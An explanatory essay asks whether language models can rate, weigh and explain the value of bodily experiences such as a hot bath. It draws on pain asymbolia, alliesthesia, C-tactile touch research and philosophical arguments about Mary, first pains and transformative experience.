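# Describing bodily experiences and grasping why they are valued: what language models learn from text

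## What is the difference between describing a bodily experience and grasping its value?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from written text. People have written a great deal about their bodies, including what a massage feels like, how bread smells, and why they had to lie down. A model trained on this writing can convincingly describe any of these experiences. It is less clear whether the model also grasps how good such experiences are and how much they matter in a person's life. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied parts of this question, often under different names.

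Take a hot bath after a cold walk. Someone who has spent two hours in sleet comes home, fills the tub and gets in. Five abilities bear on this bath:

1. Describing the sensation. A sensory description gives its quality, strength, place in the body and course over time: the sting in the toes, the heat working inwards, the moment some minutes later when the water stops feeling hot.
2. Predicting how pleasant people will say the bath is, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7.
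3. Predicting what people would give up for it, such as money, sleep or the start of a dinner.
4. Explaining why people value it, well enough to judge unfamiliar cases.
5. Being moved by it, that is, enjoying the bath or wanting it.

Describing an experience, knowing how much people value it and understanding why they value it are different abilities, and people often have one without another. A hotel manager may know to the pound what guests will pay for a room with a bathtub but have no idea why they want one. A small child who loves baths can hardly describe one.

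Explanation is the easiest ability to fake. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical assessment of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, notes that high temperatures can feel pleasant when the body is cold and unpleasant when it is warm. Someone who has only memorised that hot baths are pleasant will therefore misjudge a hot bath on an August afternoon. This is still an easy test, because many people have complained in writing about the heat. A harder test would use a situation that people have written almost nothing about, such as workers putting on a suit lined with warm water after a night shift in a cold store. Judging whether they would like it, and for how long, requires knowing why people welcome warmth when they are cold.

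Being moved by a bath differs from the other four abilities because it is a state of the bather, while the others are judgements about baths. Williams insists on this distinction. An actor who plays an injured man keeps track of the character's pain without feeling it, and a person can believe that a friend is upset without being upset. Ordinary speech reflects the same distinction. The psychology paper *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gives the example of "I feel happy when I see a family photo", which reports a feeling, and "This is a happy family photo", which classifies an object. Several research groups claimed in 2026 to have found functional counterparts of pleasure and pain inside language models, meaning internal states that play the same causal role whether or not they are consciously experienced. Williams examined three of these studies and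 judged that they do not adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Whether models feel anything is a separate, open question from the subject here, which is what they can describe, rate, weigh and explain.

### Pleasantness, weight and the human yardstick

Pleasantness, or valence, is how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. It comes in degrees and belongs to a particular episode. When someone stubs a toe, as in Williams's example, the unpleasantness begins sharply and then subsides, while the belief that stubbing a toe hurts stays in memory throughout. The bather feels part of what makes the bath pleasant through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger, heartbeat or warmth.

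Hedonic weight is how much the pleasantness of an experience counts when someone chooses between it and other goods. Two people can both rate a bath 6 out of 7 for pleasantness when only one of them would skip dinner to take it. Ratings alone do not determine hedonic weight, so a model could predict every rating correctly and still give poor advice about how to spend an evening.

Grasping the value of something means knowing why people value it, and knowing this well enough to explain it, judge new cases and weigh the value correctly. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can do this without having had the experience, and some base their arguments on what a person learns from feeling pain for the first time.

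The most common human standard for testing language models is a set of rating norms, which are averages of many people's ratings of words or stimuli. In one such set, volunteers scored 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly they related each word to touch, taste and smell, emotion and eleven other dimensions. Norms are easy to use and cover a lot of vocabulary, but a volunteer who rates the word "bath" is probably sitting at a desk and may well answer from general opinion about baths. In experience sampling, people report how they feel during or just after ordinary activities. The two methods can give different results, and when they do, a model that agrees with the norms has matched what people think about an activity but not how it felt to them.

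A model that does well at one verbal task may do badly at another. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate those same 751 nouns and measured agreement with people as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The best model reached about 0.76, not far below the estimated 0.89 or so between two groups of people. Earlier in the study, the same models had listed whatever properties came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". No model scored above 0.37 on this less guided task, against an estimated human figure of about 0.97. The models relied on word associations and produced too few properties related to emotion and internal states. Both tasks are verbal, and abstract nouns are very different from bodily experiences such as taking a bath. Still, the experiment shows that a model can rate a word sensibly for emotion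 when asked to, yet mention emotion too little when listing properties unprompted.

### How a language model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, it predicts words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example "I want a scoop of", which most people would finish with "ice cream". The training program compares the model's prediction with what the writer put and, if the prediction is wrong, adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that the right word becomes a little more likely next time.

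Learning to predict text captures a surprising amount of meaning. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. In an example that Kennington borrows from a textbook, "apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" occur near "data" and "function". Counting neighbouring words is enough to separate the fruit words from the computing words, and it requires no experience of taste. The same applies to descriptions of a hot bath. A model that has to continue the sentence "Frozen through, she got into the tub and" will guess better if its training has captured that cold people welcome hot water, that the first seconds can sting and that bathers tend to sigh. Training rewards the model for capturing such regularities without ever exposing it to heat.

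Developers then tune the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Some developers have another AI model supply part of the judgements. Human preferences therefore shape the model through this tuning as well as through the original text. However, the judges are assessing answers, and an answer about bathing can please them by being clear or kindly in tone, regardless of its accuracy about baths. If a chatbot calls a hot bath one of life's great comforts, the remark may come as much from this tuning as from anything bathers wrote.

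Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning that they learn from images, sound or other data as well as text. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, processes text, images and audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The results of an experiment on a text-only model therefore may not apply to the systems people use today.

For bodily goods, the extra data in multimodal training add less than the name may suggest. A photograph of a bath shows steam and perhaps a contented face, but not the temperature of the water or the state of the bather's feet. Kennington counts images as only a small portion of physical experience, and lists smell, touch, balance, interoception and muscle memory among the other senses to which a word's meaning can attach. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that the next generation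 of models needs to represent the body's internal states and drives as well as the outside world. A camera does not record drives such as a cold walker's need for warmth.

### What text would have to contain

Two questions follow, and each has a different kind of evidence. The first is whether a language model that describes bodily experiences well can also rate, weigh and explain them. The second is whether text contains what those abilities require.

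We naturally expect a person who has one of these abilities to have the others, because they come from the same experiences. Someone who describes a hot bath well has usually taken a few, and draws on those experiences when deciding whether to take another. A language model has never taken a bath. It learns to describe one from other people's descriptions, and it has to estimate what people would give up for one from whatever writers happen to reveal about their sacrifices. These may be different passages by different authors, and there may be many of one kind and few of the other. Fluent description is therefore weaker evidence of the other abilities in a model than in a person.

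Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or matter and how often people write about them. Millions of people take a hot bath or shower every evening without writing about it, but they might review a weekend at an expensive spa. A model that treated frequency of mention as a measure of importance would wrongly rank the spa weekend above the daily bath or shower.

The good of a bath is hard to put into words, so writers mention things that are easier to describe, such as that heat relaxes the muscles, that the salts come from the Dead Sea, or that the tub is cast iron. An articulate proxy is something easy to word, such as a health benefit or a recipe's origin, that writers mention in place of a good that is hard to word. Proxies are often true and sometimes relevant, but a reader who knows baths only from text could mistake them for the main reason people value baths. That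 reader would expect people to give up bathing if the health benefit turned out to be false, though most bathers would continue.

So if a model weighs bodily goods badly, the cause may be the model itself or the text it learned from. More text of the same sort could help if the problem is the model, but it would do little if people leave a good out of their writing or write about a proxy instead.

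### Two starting views

Kennington, a computer scientist, argues that words without experience lack their deeper meaning. For people, he says, the meaning of "chair" includes having seen chairs, the muscle memory of fitting into them, and the relief of sitting down after a long time standing. Many words also carry a feeling of good or bad, and in his view the text itself does not contain this bodily, emotional content. A language model can learn to talk about quenching a thirst or resting tired legs, but it has never done either, so he considers it at a disadvantage with the deeper meanings of those words. Experience also makes a difference between people, since someone who has lived through cancer, or watched a relative do so, understands more by the word than its definition.

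Others have held versions of this view, some stronger. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which surveys the debate, attributes to Bender and Koller the claim that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning. It also reports Lake and Murphy's more limited claim that models trained on text approximate people's judgements of which words are similar, but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry.

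The opposing view starts from how much writers reveal unintentionally. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), the economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested a model by having it choose between written life stories. They describe the body of human writing as "rich with implicit information about what people value". It shows which lives sound appealing, which trade-offs feel fair and whose circumstances people envy or pity. On this view, a model can learn how much people value a bath without any author stating it, because many mention hurrying home to one or their fury when the boiler broke, and training picks up the pattern. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, whom the survey also covers, argue that language models can meet the conditions for reference, the connection between words and the world, without having a body.

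The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Kennington accepts that a language model can most likely learn what is meaningful to humans if someone wrote it down in the model's training text. Abdel Haq and colleagues ask only whether a model's choices carry statistical information about people's choices, and don't claim that models understand human preferences in any deep sense. So both could accept that a model predicts ratings and trade-offs accurately. They would still disagree about whether it could explain why the bath is good, and they expect different amounts of what is meaningful to humans to have been written down.

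*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position between them. On this account, human writing contains the products of people's sensory and social contact with the world, and a model can use these without having such contact itself. This works where the training text has enough consistent, accurate and well-distributed examples, and fails elsewhere. Performance should therefore vary from one bodily good to another, and a single verdict on "bodily experience" would hide most of the important differences.

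*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sensations from inside the body remain difficult for models to learn from language, even though language pools the experience of many people and a model can recover much of the structure they share. If that is right, models should have more trouble with warmth, hunger and tiredness than with the look of a bathroom, and the relief a cold walker feels on getting into hot water would be among the hardest things to learn from text.

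## How do a sensation and its pleasantness come apart in people?

A person in pain can usually say how strong the pain is and how unpleasant it is. Researchers who want separate answers sometimes explain the difference by comparing pain to the sound of a radio. As the volume rises, a listener can report both how loud the sound is and how much it bothers them. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, gave this explanation to a man before they put his hand in ice water. When an interviewer asked him for an example of something painful that did not bother him, he chose the finger prick for his diabetes tests, which he said hurts but is something he has to do.

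Stronger pain is usually more unpleasant, so a description of a pain is normally a fair guide to how much the person minds it. But brain damage, surgery, a change in body temperature or a change in the speed of a soft brush on the skin can separate a sensation from its pleasantness. A reader could then have a fully accurate description of the sensation and still not know whether the person likes it.

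### Pain that people do not mind

In 1928 the physicians Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but did not seem to find painful stimuli unpleasant. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes their report that she reacted weakly or not at all when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and that she never tried to avoid the investigator. Doctors now call this condition pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, although *Pain asymbolia*, a German-language history of the condition, suggests that it may be more common than doctors assume. The 1928 patient also had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of speech, so her doctors had to infer what she felt largely from what she did.

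Later cases are clearer. In *Asymbolia for pain*, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) described six patients with damage to one side of the brain. All six could recognize a painful stimulus as painful, but they did not pull away, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. Five also ignored verbal threats. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula, a fold of cortex that processes signals from inside the body. Berthier and his colleagues proposed that the damage had cut the connections between the areas that register a sensation and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion.

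Surgeons have deliberately produced a similar indifference. *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* (Goldstick, 2023) quotes a 1948 report by Hawkes and Gotten on ten dying patients who had a pre-frontal lobotomy, which cuts connections at the front of the brain, because nothing else relieved their pain. Afterwards all ten said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. Reports from ten dying people after major brain surgery are limited evidence, and lobotomy tends to flatten emotion in general. The reports are still informative about pain because, according to Gerrans, lobotomy patients say that its intensity and nature have not changed. Their automatic reactions to a harmful stimulus are intact and often exaggerated, whereas Berthier's patients did not even flinch.

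A person can also dislike a sensation without being able to describe it fully. Ploner et al. (1999) tested a man with impaired sensation in his left hand who could describe an unpleasant reaction to a stimulus but could not say where on his body the stimulus was.

### Disputes over asymbolia

Researchers disagree about which brain areas make pain unpleasant. The man who pricks his finger for diabetes tests, known in the literature as Roger, had a viral infection at 28 that destroyed 90% of his insula. It also destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and his entire amygdala, two other areas that many researchers had linked to the suffering in pain. In ice water tests, he cried out and took his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for healthy men. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three trials out of four, which suggests that these areas aren't necessary for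 suffering. Feinstein and colleagues also point out that no study had replicated the 1988 finding of asymbolia after insula damage. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, still lists asymbolia as an occasional result of such damage.

Both findings could be correct. Berthier tested his patients soon after their strokes, whereas Roger was 55 when Feinstein's group described him, and his brain had had decades to reorganise. Feinstein and his co-authors consider such recovery plausible. Roger's case therefore weakens the claim that the insula is necessary for suffering, but the six patients may still not have minded their pain.

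Philosophers disagree about what these patients experience. Nikola Grahek, whose book brought asymbolia to their attention, described it as pain without painfulness, in which the sensation remains but its unpleasantness is gone. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. His account better fits the patients who ignored threats, because a missing component of pain would not explain why someone ignores a threat. Griffith and Kind, in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, reject the assumption that these patients are in pain at all. In 1968, the pain researchers Melzack and Casey faced a similar question about soldiers at the Battle of Anzio who had extensive wounds and denied being in pain, yet complained vigorously about a clumsy needle. As Goldstick recounts, they thought it more reasonable to say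 that the soldiers felt no pain from their wounds than to accept "the paradox of nonpainful pain".

Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find Griffith and Kind's reasons weak, but add that nobody can settle the matter without first deciding how to classify the condition. Klein and Duval's earlier history, *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?* (2023), traces the disagreement to a split between German and French traditions. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "pain". On any of these readings, a patient can correctly identify a pinprick and not be bothered by it.

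Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, uses asymbolia to test theories of what makes pain unpleasant. On the standard account, people with asymbolia have experiences that represent bodily damage, but these experiences are not bad for them to undergo. Unpleasantness must therefore involve more than representing damage. The philosopher David Bain suggests that an unpleasant pain also represents the damage as bad for the person. Mitchell doubts that this is enough, partly because someone can believe that an injury is bad for them without the belief hurting. If Mitchell is right, adding "and this is bad for me" to a perfect description of an injury would still not capture the pain's unpleasantness.

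### The same warmth, pleasant or unpleasant

Healthy people show a more ordinary separation every day. In an article in *Science* in 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac used the word alliesthesia for the way a stimulus becomes pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. His later review, *Sensory pleasure*, gives temperature as the easiest case to observe. Imagine a woman who puts one hand into a bowl of water at 40 °C on two occasions:

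1. On the first occasion she has been out in the cold for so long that her internal temperature has fallen below normal.
2. She puts her hand in and describes the sensation as warm, fairly strong and even, up to the wrist. It is pleasant. The water is supplying heat that her body lacks.
3. On the second occasion she has been working in a hot kitchen and her internal temperature is above normal.
4. She puts the same hand into water at the same 40 °C and may well describe it in the same words. Now it is unpleasant, and she would prefer a bowl of cold water.

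The quality, strength, place and duration of the sensation could be identical on both occasions, but her internal temperature has changed, and with it the usefulness of the heat. Cabanac's rule is roughly that a stimulus feels good when it helps bring the body back towards its normal state. The rule also explains why sweet food is more pleasant to a hungry person than to a full one.

Usefulness does not fully explain why a sensation is pleasant. Cabanac also counted acquired likes and dislikes for particular foods as alliesthesia, so a person's history with a food matters as well as their hunger. Meeting a need can also remove pleasure without causing displeasure. In experiments on rats, a filling meal reduced the animals' positive reactions to a sweet taste but did not increase their signs of aversion. The woman in the hot kitchen, by contrast, actively dislikes the warm water.

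### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward into liking, the pleasure of getting something, and wanting, the motivation to get it. Rats cannot report how much they like something, so Berridge measures liking by their reactions to tastes. A rat given sugar licks its lips, while a rat given something bitter gapes, shakes its head and frantically wipes its mouth. Human infants also gape when they taste something bitter.

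In the best-known experiments, Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the rat brain circuits that many researchers then associated with pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Increasing dopamine activity made animals work harder for sugar, but they did not show more pleasure when they got it. Dopamine therefore appears to drive wanting much more than liking.

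One objection is that licking could be a reflex. Rats still lick and gape after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain, and few people think a brainstem alone can enjoy anything. In Berridge's favour, intact rats react more strongly when hungry than when full, and human ratings of pleasantness change in the same way, which suggests that the rats' reactions depend on more than taste. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction, and leaves open whether the animal consciously enjoys anything.

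Liking a touch and wanting more of it can be hard to tell apart in people. In *Touch Satiety*, volunteers rated how much they liked repeated stroking and how much they wanted more of it. Over the repetitions, both ratings fell slightly at 3 cm per second but did not fall significantly at slower or faster speeds. Even after 40 repetitions, nobody found the stroking very unpleasant at any speed. In everyday life, liking and wanting probably rise and fall together most of the time.

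What people give up for something is direct evidence only of how much they want it, so it is an uncertain guide to how pleasant they find it. For example, a man who skips a bath to cross town for cigarettes at midnight might have enjoyed the bath more.

### Stroking speed and C-tactile fibres

Touch gives researchers a rare chance to compare pleasantness with the activity of single nerve fibres. Most of what people can report about an object on the skin, such as its texture and exact position, depends on thick fibres insulated with myelin. Hairy skin also contains C-tactile fibres, which are thin and have no myelin. They conduct signals at only about one metre per second, which is too slow to be much use for identifying objects.

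Löken, Wessberg and colleagues (2009), in *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans*, recorded from individual nerve fibres while a soft brush moved across the skin at six speeds between 0.1 and 30 cm per second, and asked people how pleasant the brushing was. The unmyelinated C-tactile fibres fired most vigorously at intermediate speeds, from 1 to 10 cm per second, which people also found the most pleasant. The myelinated fibres did not show this pattern.

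Ratings of how intense the touch feels behave differently. Marshall, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans*, found that intensity rose steadily with speed, while pleasantness rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to the pleasantness ratings of 19 patients:

*y* = 6.22 + 1.88*x* − 2.07*x*²

Here *y* is the pleasantness rating and *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the speed in centimetres per second. The curve peaks where *x* is 1.88 ÷ (2 × 2.07), or about 0.45, which corresponds to 2.8 cm per second. It gives ratings of about 4.7 at 0.3 cm per second, 6.6 at 3 and 4.5 at 30. The slowest and fastest strokes are almost equally pleasant, although one feels much more intense than the other. The fit is loose, with speed accounting for only 22% of the variation in the ratings. For 14 of the 19 patients, the curve fit the individual's ratings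 better than a straight line did.

C-tactile fibres also contribute very little that anyone could describe. Pawling, Cannon and colleagues (2017), in *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value*, note that patients who have lost their large myelinated fibres but kept their C-fibres find the sensation of gentle stroking rather vague. Birznieks (2025), in *C‐tactile afferents*, makes the stronger claim that the fibres evoke no specific conscious perception of touch. If so, even the most careful description of how a caress feels on the skin would leave out part of what makes it pleasant.

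Later work has made C-tactile fibres look less like a dedicated channel for pleasure. Surgeons treated Marshall's patients for severe cancer pain by destroying a spinal cord pathway that researchers believed carried C-tactile signals. The operation greatly reduced their pain and abolished itch, and most could no longer feel temperature on the affected side, but their ratings of pleasant touch did not change. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the patients might have learned over a lifetime which stroking speeds are pleasant and now be judging from their myelinated fibres alone. Löken (2009), in *A pathway for pleasant touch*, reports that people with an inherited shortage of C-fibres give atypical pleasantness ratings, which fits this suggestion, since they would have had less chance to learn the usual pattern. Case, Madian and colleagues (2023), in *Aβ-CT Affective Touch*, found that the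 pleasantness of gentle stroking also depends on myelinated fibres.

The palm presents another difficulty because it has few C-tactile fibres. *The skin‐brain connection and pleasant touch as supportive care for psychocutaneous disorders* cites a meta-analysis of 23 publications in which people found touch equally pleasant on hairy and hairless skin. In *Touch perceptions across skin sites*, very fast stroking was less pleasant than slow stroking on the forehead, arm, shin and thigh, but not significantly so on the palm. Löken found that the order of brushing also matters. People rated brushing as less pleasant on the palm than on the arm when the palm came first, but about equally pleasant when the arm came first or the two alternated.

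People also differ in how much the speed of stroking affects their pleasure. *Hold me or stroke me?* found that pleasantness rose and fell more steeply with speed in volunteers who had more positive attitudes to affectionate touch and more experience of it. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020) conclude in *Pleasantness Only?* that C-tactile firing often but not always matches pleasantness. The 2009 result still holds well for group averages, but it can't be used to infer how pleasant a particular person finds a touch from the firing of a fibre or the speed of the brush.

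### What a learner needs besides the stimulus

Anyone trying to learn how pleasant things are from other people's reports has to know what state those people were in. Take the bowl of water at 40 °C again, and suppose that people rate it from −3 to +3. In this invented example, everyone who is too cold gives it +2 and everyone who is too hot gives it −2. Four reports in five come from cold people. A learner who knows only the temperature of the water, and wants to keep the squared error as small as possible, should predict the average:

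(0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × −2) = 1.2

This prediction is wrong for everybody. It is 0.8 too low for the cold people and 3.2 too high for the hot ones, who would be told to expect something pleasant and then dislike it. More reports of the same kind would not help, because they leave out whether each person was cold or hot. Given that information, the learner can predict every rating exactly.

A learner would have to represent more than body temperature. Hunger changes how pleasant sweetness is, and how pleasant it is to be stroked can depend on the part of the body and on what the person felt just before. Someone with pain asymbolia may not mind a burn at all. A good nurse handles much of this by asking whether a patient is cold before running the bath. A learner that has only text has to find the same information there, and "I was still shivering when I got in" may be better evidence of how good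 the bath felt than a paragraph about the water.

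## Must one have felt an experience to know why it is valued?

Someone who has never been cold could still use a rule about body temperature to predict that a shivering bather will welcome hot water. It is harder to say whether they would know why the bather welcomes it. Philosophers have argued about this question mainly through pain, which is a convenient case because almost everybody agrees that pain is bad and a few people have never felt it.

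### Mary and the first burn

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black and white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black and white television. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that not all information is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Daniel Dennett thinks that someone who really knew all the physical facts could work it out.

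For the value of a bath, it makes little difference whether Jackson refuted physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. It matters more whether Mary's new knowledge includes anything about value, and red is a poor test of that because few people much mind whether they see it. Guy Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) uses a better one. He asks what happens when a person feels pain for the first time, and answers that she gains new normative knowledge, that is, knowledge of what is good or bad or of what she has reason to do. His target is internalism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she wants, or would want if she thought clearly. In outline, the argument is:

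1. Someone who has never felt pain can know all about injuries, nerves and her own desires.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns that it is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it.
3. If internalism were true, her reasons would come from her desires, and the feel of the pain could not teach her a new reason.
4. It does teach her one, so internalism is false.

An internalist can reply that the burn gives her a new desire, for the burning to stop, and that the new reason comes from this desire. The dispute is then about whether she wants the pain to stop because it is bad, or it is bad because she wants it to stop. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the philosophy of motivation, normativity, and self-knowledge*, takes the first view. He also argues for taking seriously the idea that people can know by introspection that a pain is bad, much as directly as they know that they have a headache.

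Even if Kahane and Kinakin are right about how people usually learn that pain is bad, a woman who cannot feel pain could have learned it from other people. Most of us know that arsenic is poisonous only because someone told us. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. Broad thought even this archangel could not know what ammonia smells like "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". The first exception matters here because the woman grows up among people who constantly tell her that burns hurt and that hurting is awful. If those people are reliable, she knows that pain is bad. She can even know that it is bad apart from any injury, because she hears people complain about headaches they know to be harmless.

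Kahane's critics and supporters agree that she would still be missing the feeling itself. It is less clear what she would be missing about its value, but most plausibly it is an explanation of why people mind the feeling so much.

### What a first pain explains

Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, defends that candidate. She imagines that Mary was born unable to feel pain, knows everything about its physiology, and finds a cure for her own condition. Then Mary burns her hand. Kahane would say that she now learns why people should avoid pain. Mørch adds that she learns why people do in fact try to avoid it, which is a question for psychology more than for ethics. The part of her argument that concerns explanation has three premises:

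1. Nothing that a person can know without experience gives an ultimate explanation of a general regularity, or allows anyone to predict one without first observing cases.
2. Knowing how pain feels does both for the regularity that pain makes people try to avoid it.
3. Knowledge that explains and predicts in this way is knowledge of real facts, in this case facts about the power of pain to make people avoid it.

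If all three are true, there are explanatory facts that nobody can know without experience.

Mørch calls an explanation ultimate if it leaves no further "why?" to ask. A chemist can explain a law of chemistry by the laws of physics, but if someone asks why the laws of physics hold, sooner or later the only answer is that they just do. Mørch thinks pain is different. Mary looks at her burned hand and understands that people avoid pain because it feels like this. She does not go on to ask why a feeling like this makes people avoid it, or if she does, she can answer by attending to the burn again.

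The regularity has apparent exceptions. People clean wounds even though it stings, and some accept painful punishments because they think they deserve them. Mørch counts these as cases where another motive interferes, and claims only that nobody pursues pain for no reason. She limits the claim to unpleasant pain, because people with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant. People also take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless, so they don't avoid pain only because they think it is dangerous.

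Mørch supports the point about prediction with a second character, Maya, who has never felt pain and does not know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can tell at once, from this single experience, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some reason not to. In another version, Maya is so interested in the nature of experience that she holds on to an electrified wire to study the pain. She never sees herself try to escape it, but Mørch thinks she would still conclude that she would have let go if she had been less determined.

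Defenders of the ability hypothesis, chiefly David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, would describe both women differently. They hold that a new experience gives people skills but no new facts. Mary can now recognise, remember and imagine pain. Lewis also included the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining situations. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily say whether they would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Maya's prediction could be such a skill. Evolution might have given people an inborn expectation that others will avoid this feeling, just as infants seem to expect that objects cannot push each other from a distance.

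Mørch accepts that this might account for the prediction, but not for the explanation. An inborn expectation that objects must touch to affect each other gives no insight into why they must, and with a little effort anyone can imagine a magnet-like force acting across a gap. But she finds it impossible to imagine agony that makes a person want more of it purely because of how it feels.

This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what people can imagine, and those people have felt pain and tried to escape it all their lives. That long association might make any other response to pain seem impossible. Mørch answers that we normally trust appearances unless we have a reason not to. This supports her conclusion somewhat, but much less than an experiment would.

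Mary's gain is also small. Before the burn she already knew that people avoid pain, how hard they try, and what they will pay a dentist for an injection, and the burn doesn't improve her knowledge of any of this. The philosopher Herbert Feigl made a similar point in 1958. He imagined a Martian that has no feelings of compassion or piety but can predict everything humans do, including what they will say at a ceremony to commemorate the armistice. Feigl thought the Martian would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from familiarity with such feelings. If Mørch is right, it would also lack an explanation, though it could still give reliable advice about what to say at the ceremony.

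The explanation "because it feels like this" works only for someone who has had the feeling, so writing cannot convey it to anyone who hasn't. On paper it becomes "because it hurts", and Feigl's Martian could reasonably ask why people avoid things that hurt. The Martian could then read that hurting is unpleasant, that people cannot ignore it and that it spoils everything else they are doing. These answers are true and useful, but each would leave the Martian with another question.

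### Comparing pleasures and choosing new ones

Grasping the value of something also means judging correctly how it compares with other things. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge which is better. In his view, if all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more valuable. If they disagree, the majority's preference decides.

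Mill's test requires the judges to have had both experiences, but not the people who use their verdict. The test would be of little use if only the judges could learn the result. A man who has never had a massage can find out whether people who have tried both prefer massages to concerts, and plan a friend's birthday accordingly. He is relying on testimony about value, like someone who picks a restaurant because several well-travelled friends recommend it.

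Identifying the qualified judges is harder. Someone who raves about an hour in a flotation tank may never have compared it with a nap. Many people who write about luxury hotels sleep in them for work, and don't say how the hotel bed compares with their own bed after a week away. Mill's test also assumes that judges choose what they enjoy more, but people can want one thing more and enjoy another more.

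L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), raises a problem for people choosing something new for themselves. One of her examples is the durian, a fruit with a powerful smell that some people love and others find disgusting. Her argument has these steps:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person must judge how good each outcome would be for her.
2. For many choices, this depends on what the outcome would be like to experience.
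3. Some experiences are so new that nobody can know what they are like beforehand.
4. Nobody can therefore make such choices rationally in the usual way, by comparing what the outcomes would be like.

Paul calls these experiences epistemically transformative because they teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise. Some are also personally transformative because they change what the person cares about. Paul's main example of both is having a first child.

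Richard Pettigrew, among others, has replied that people can treat the value of a new experience as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose that a woman has never been in a sauna and is deciding between a sauna and a film. She expects to rate the film at +0.5 on a scale from −3 to +3. Of the people who resemble her in relevant ways, 70% rated their first sauna at +2 and 30% at −1. The value she should expect is

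(0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × −1) = 1.1

so she should try the sauna. She can work this out without any idea of what it is like. The figures are invented, but people follow the same reasoning whenever they try a dish because others like it.

The difficulty is deciding which people resemble her. If she hates hot weather, and only 20% of those who hate hot weather liked their first sauna, the same sum gives −0.4 and she should see the film. She can get this right without having been in a sauna, but she needs to know which facts about herself matter and to have reports from people who share them.

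Paul objects that a person who decides like this lets statistics about other people settle an intimate decision, and gives up making it from her own point of view. The objection has some force when someone is deciding whether to become a parent. Parents' reports are also hard to use, because having children has changed the preferences they judge by. A sauna or a massage rarely changes anyone so deeply. For ordinary bodily pleasures, treating the decision as a choice under uncertainty seems a good answer to Paul, and an adviser choosing for someone else has no point of view of their own to give up.

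Mark Johnston would probably think that relying on reports leaves something out. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001) he argues that feelings such as delight or disgust reveal how appealing or repellent things are, much as sight reveals their shapes. When a cake looks delicious to someone, the feeling presents the cake as worth eating, so her desire for it makes sense to her. The feeling is not a private reaction that she adds after observing the cake. If she merely believed the cake was good because a reliable friend had said so, she could still eat it, but she would not see the point of eating it in the same way.

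One reply to Johnston is that someone can know what a feeling discloses without having it. A blind cook can know from her assistant that the tomatoes are ripe and red. What a bath discloses also depends on whether the person is cold or hot. Johnston could accept both points, since the bath may really be good for a cold person and bad for a hot one. His claim is mostly about what makes people's own choices intelligible to them. A nurse can run a bath for a patient without finding the water inviting.

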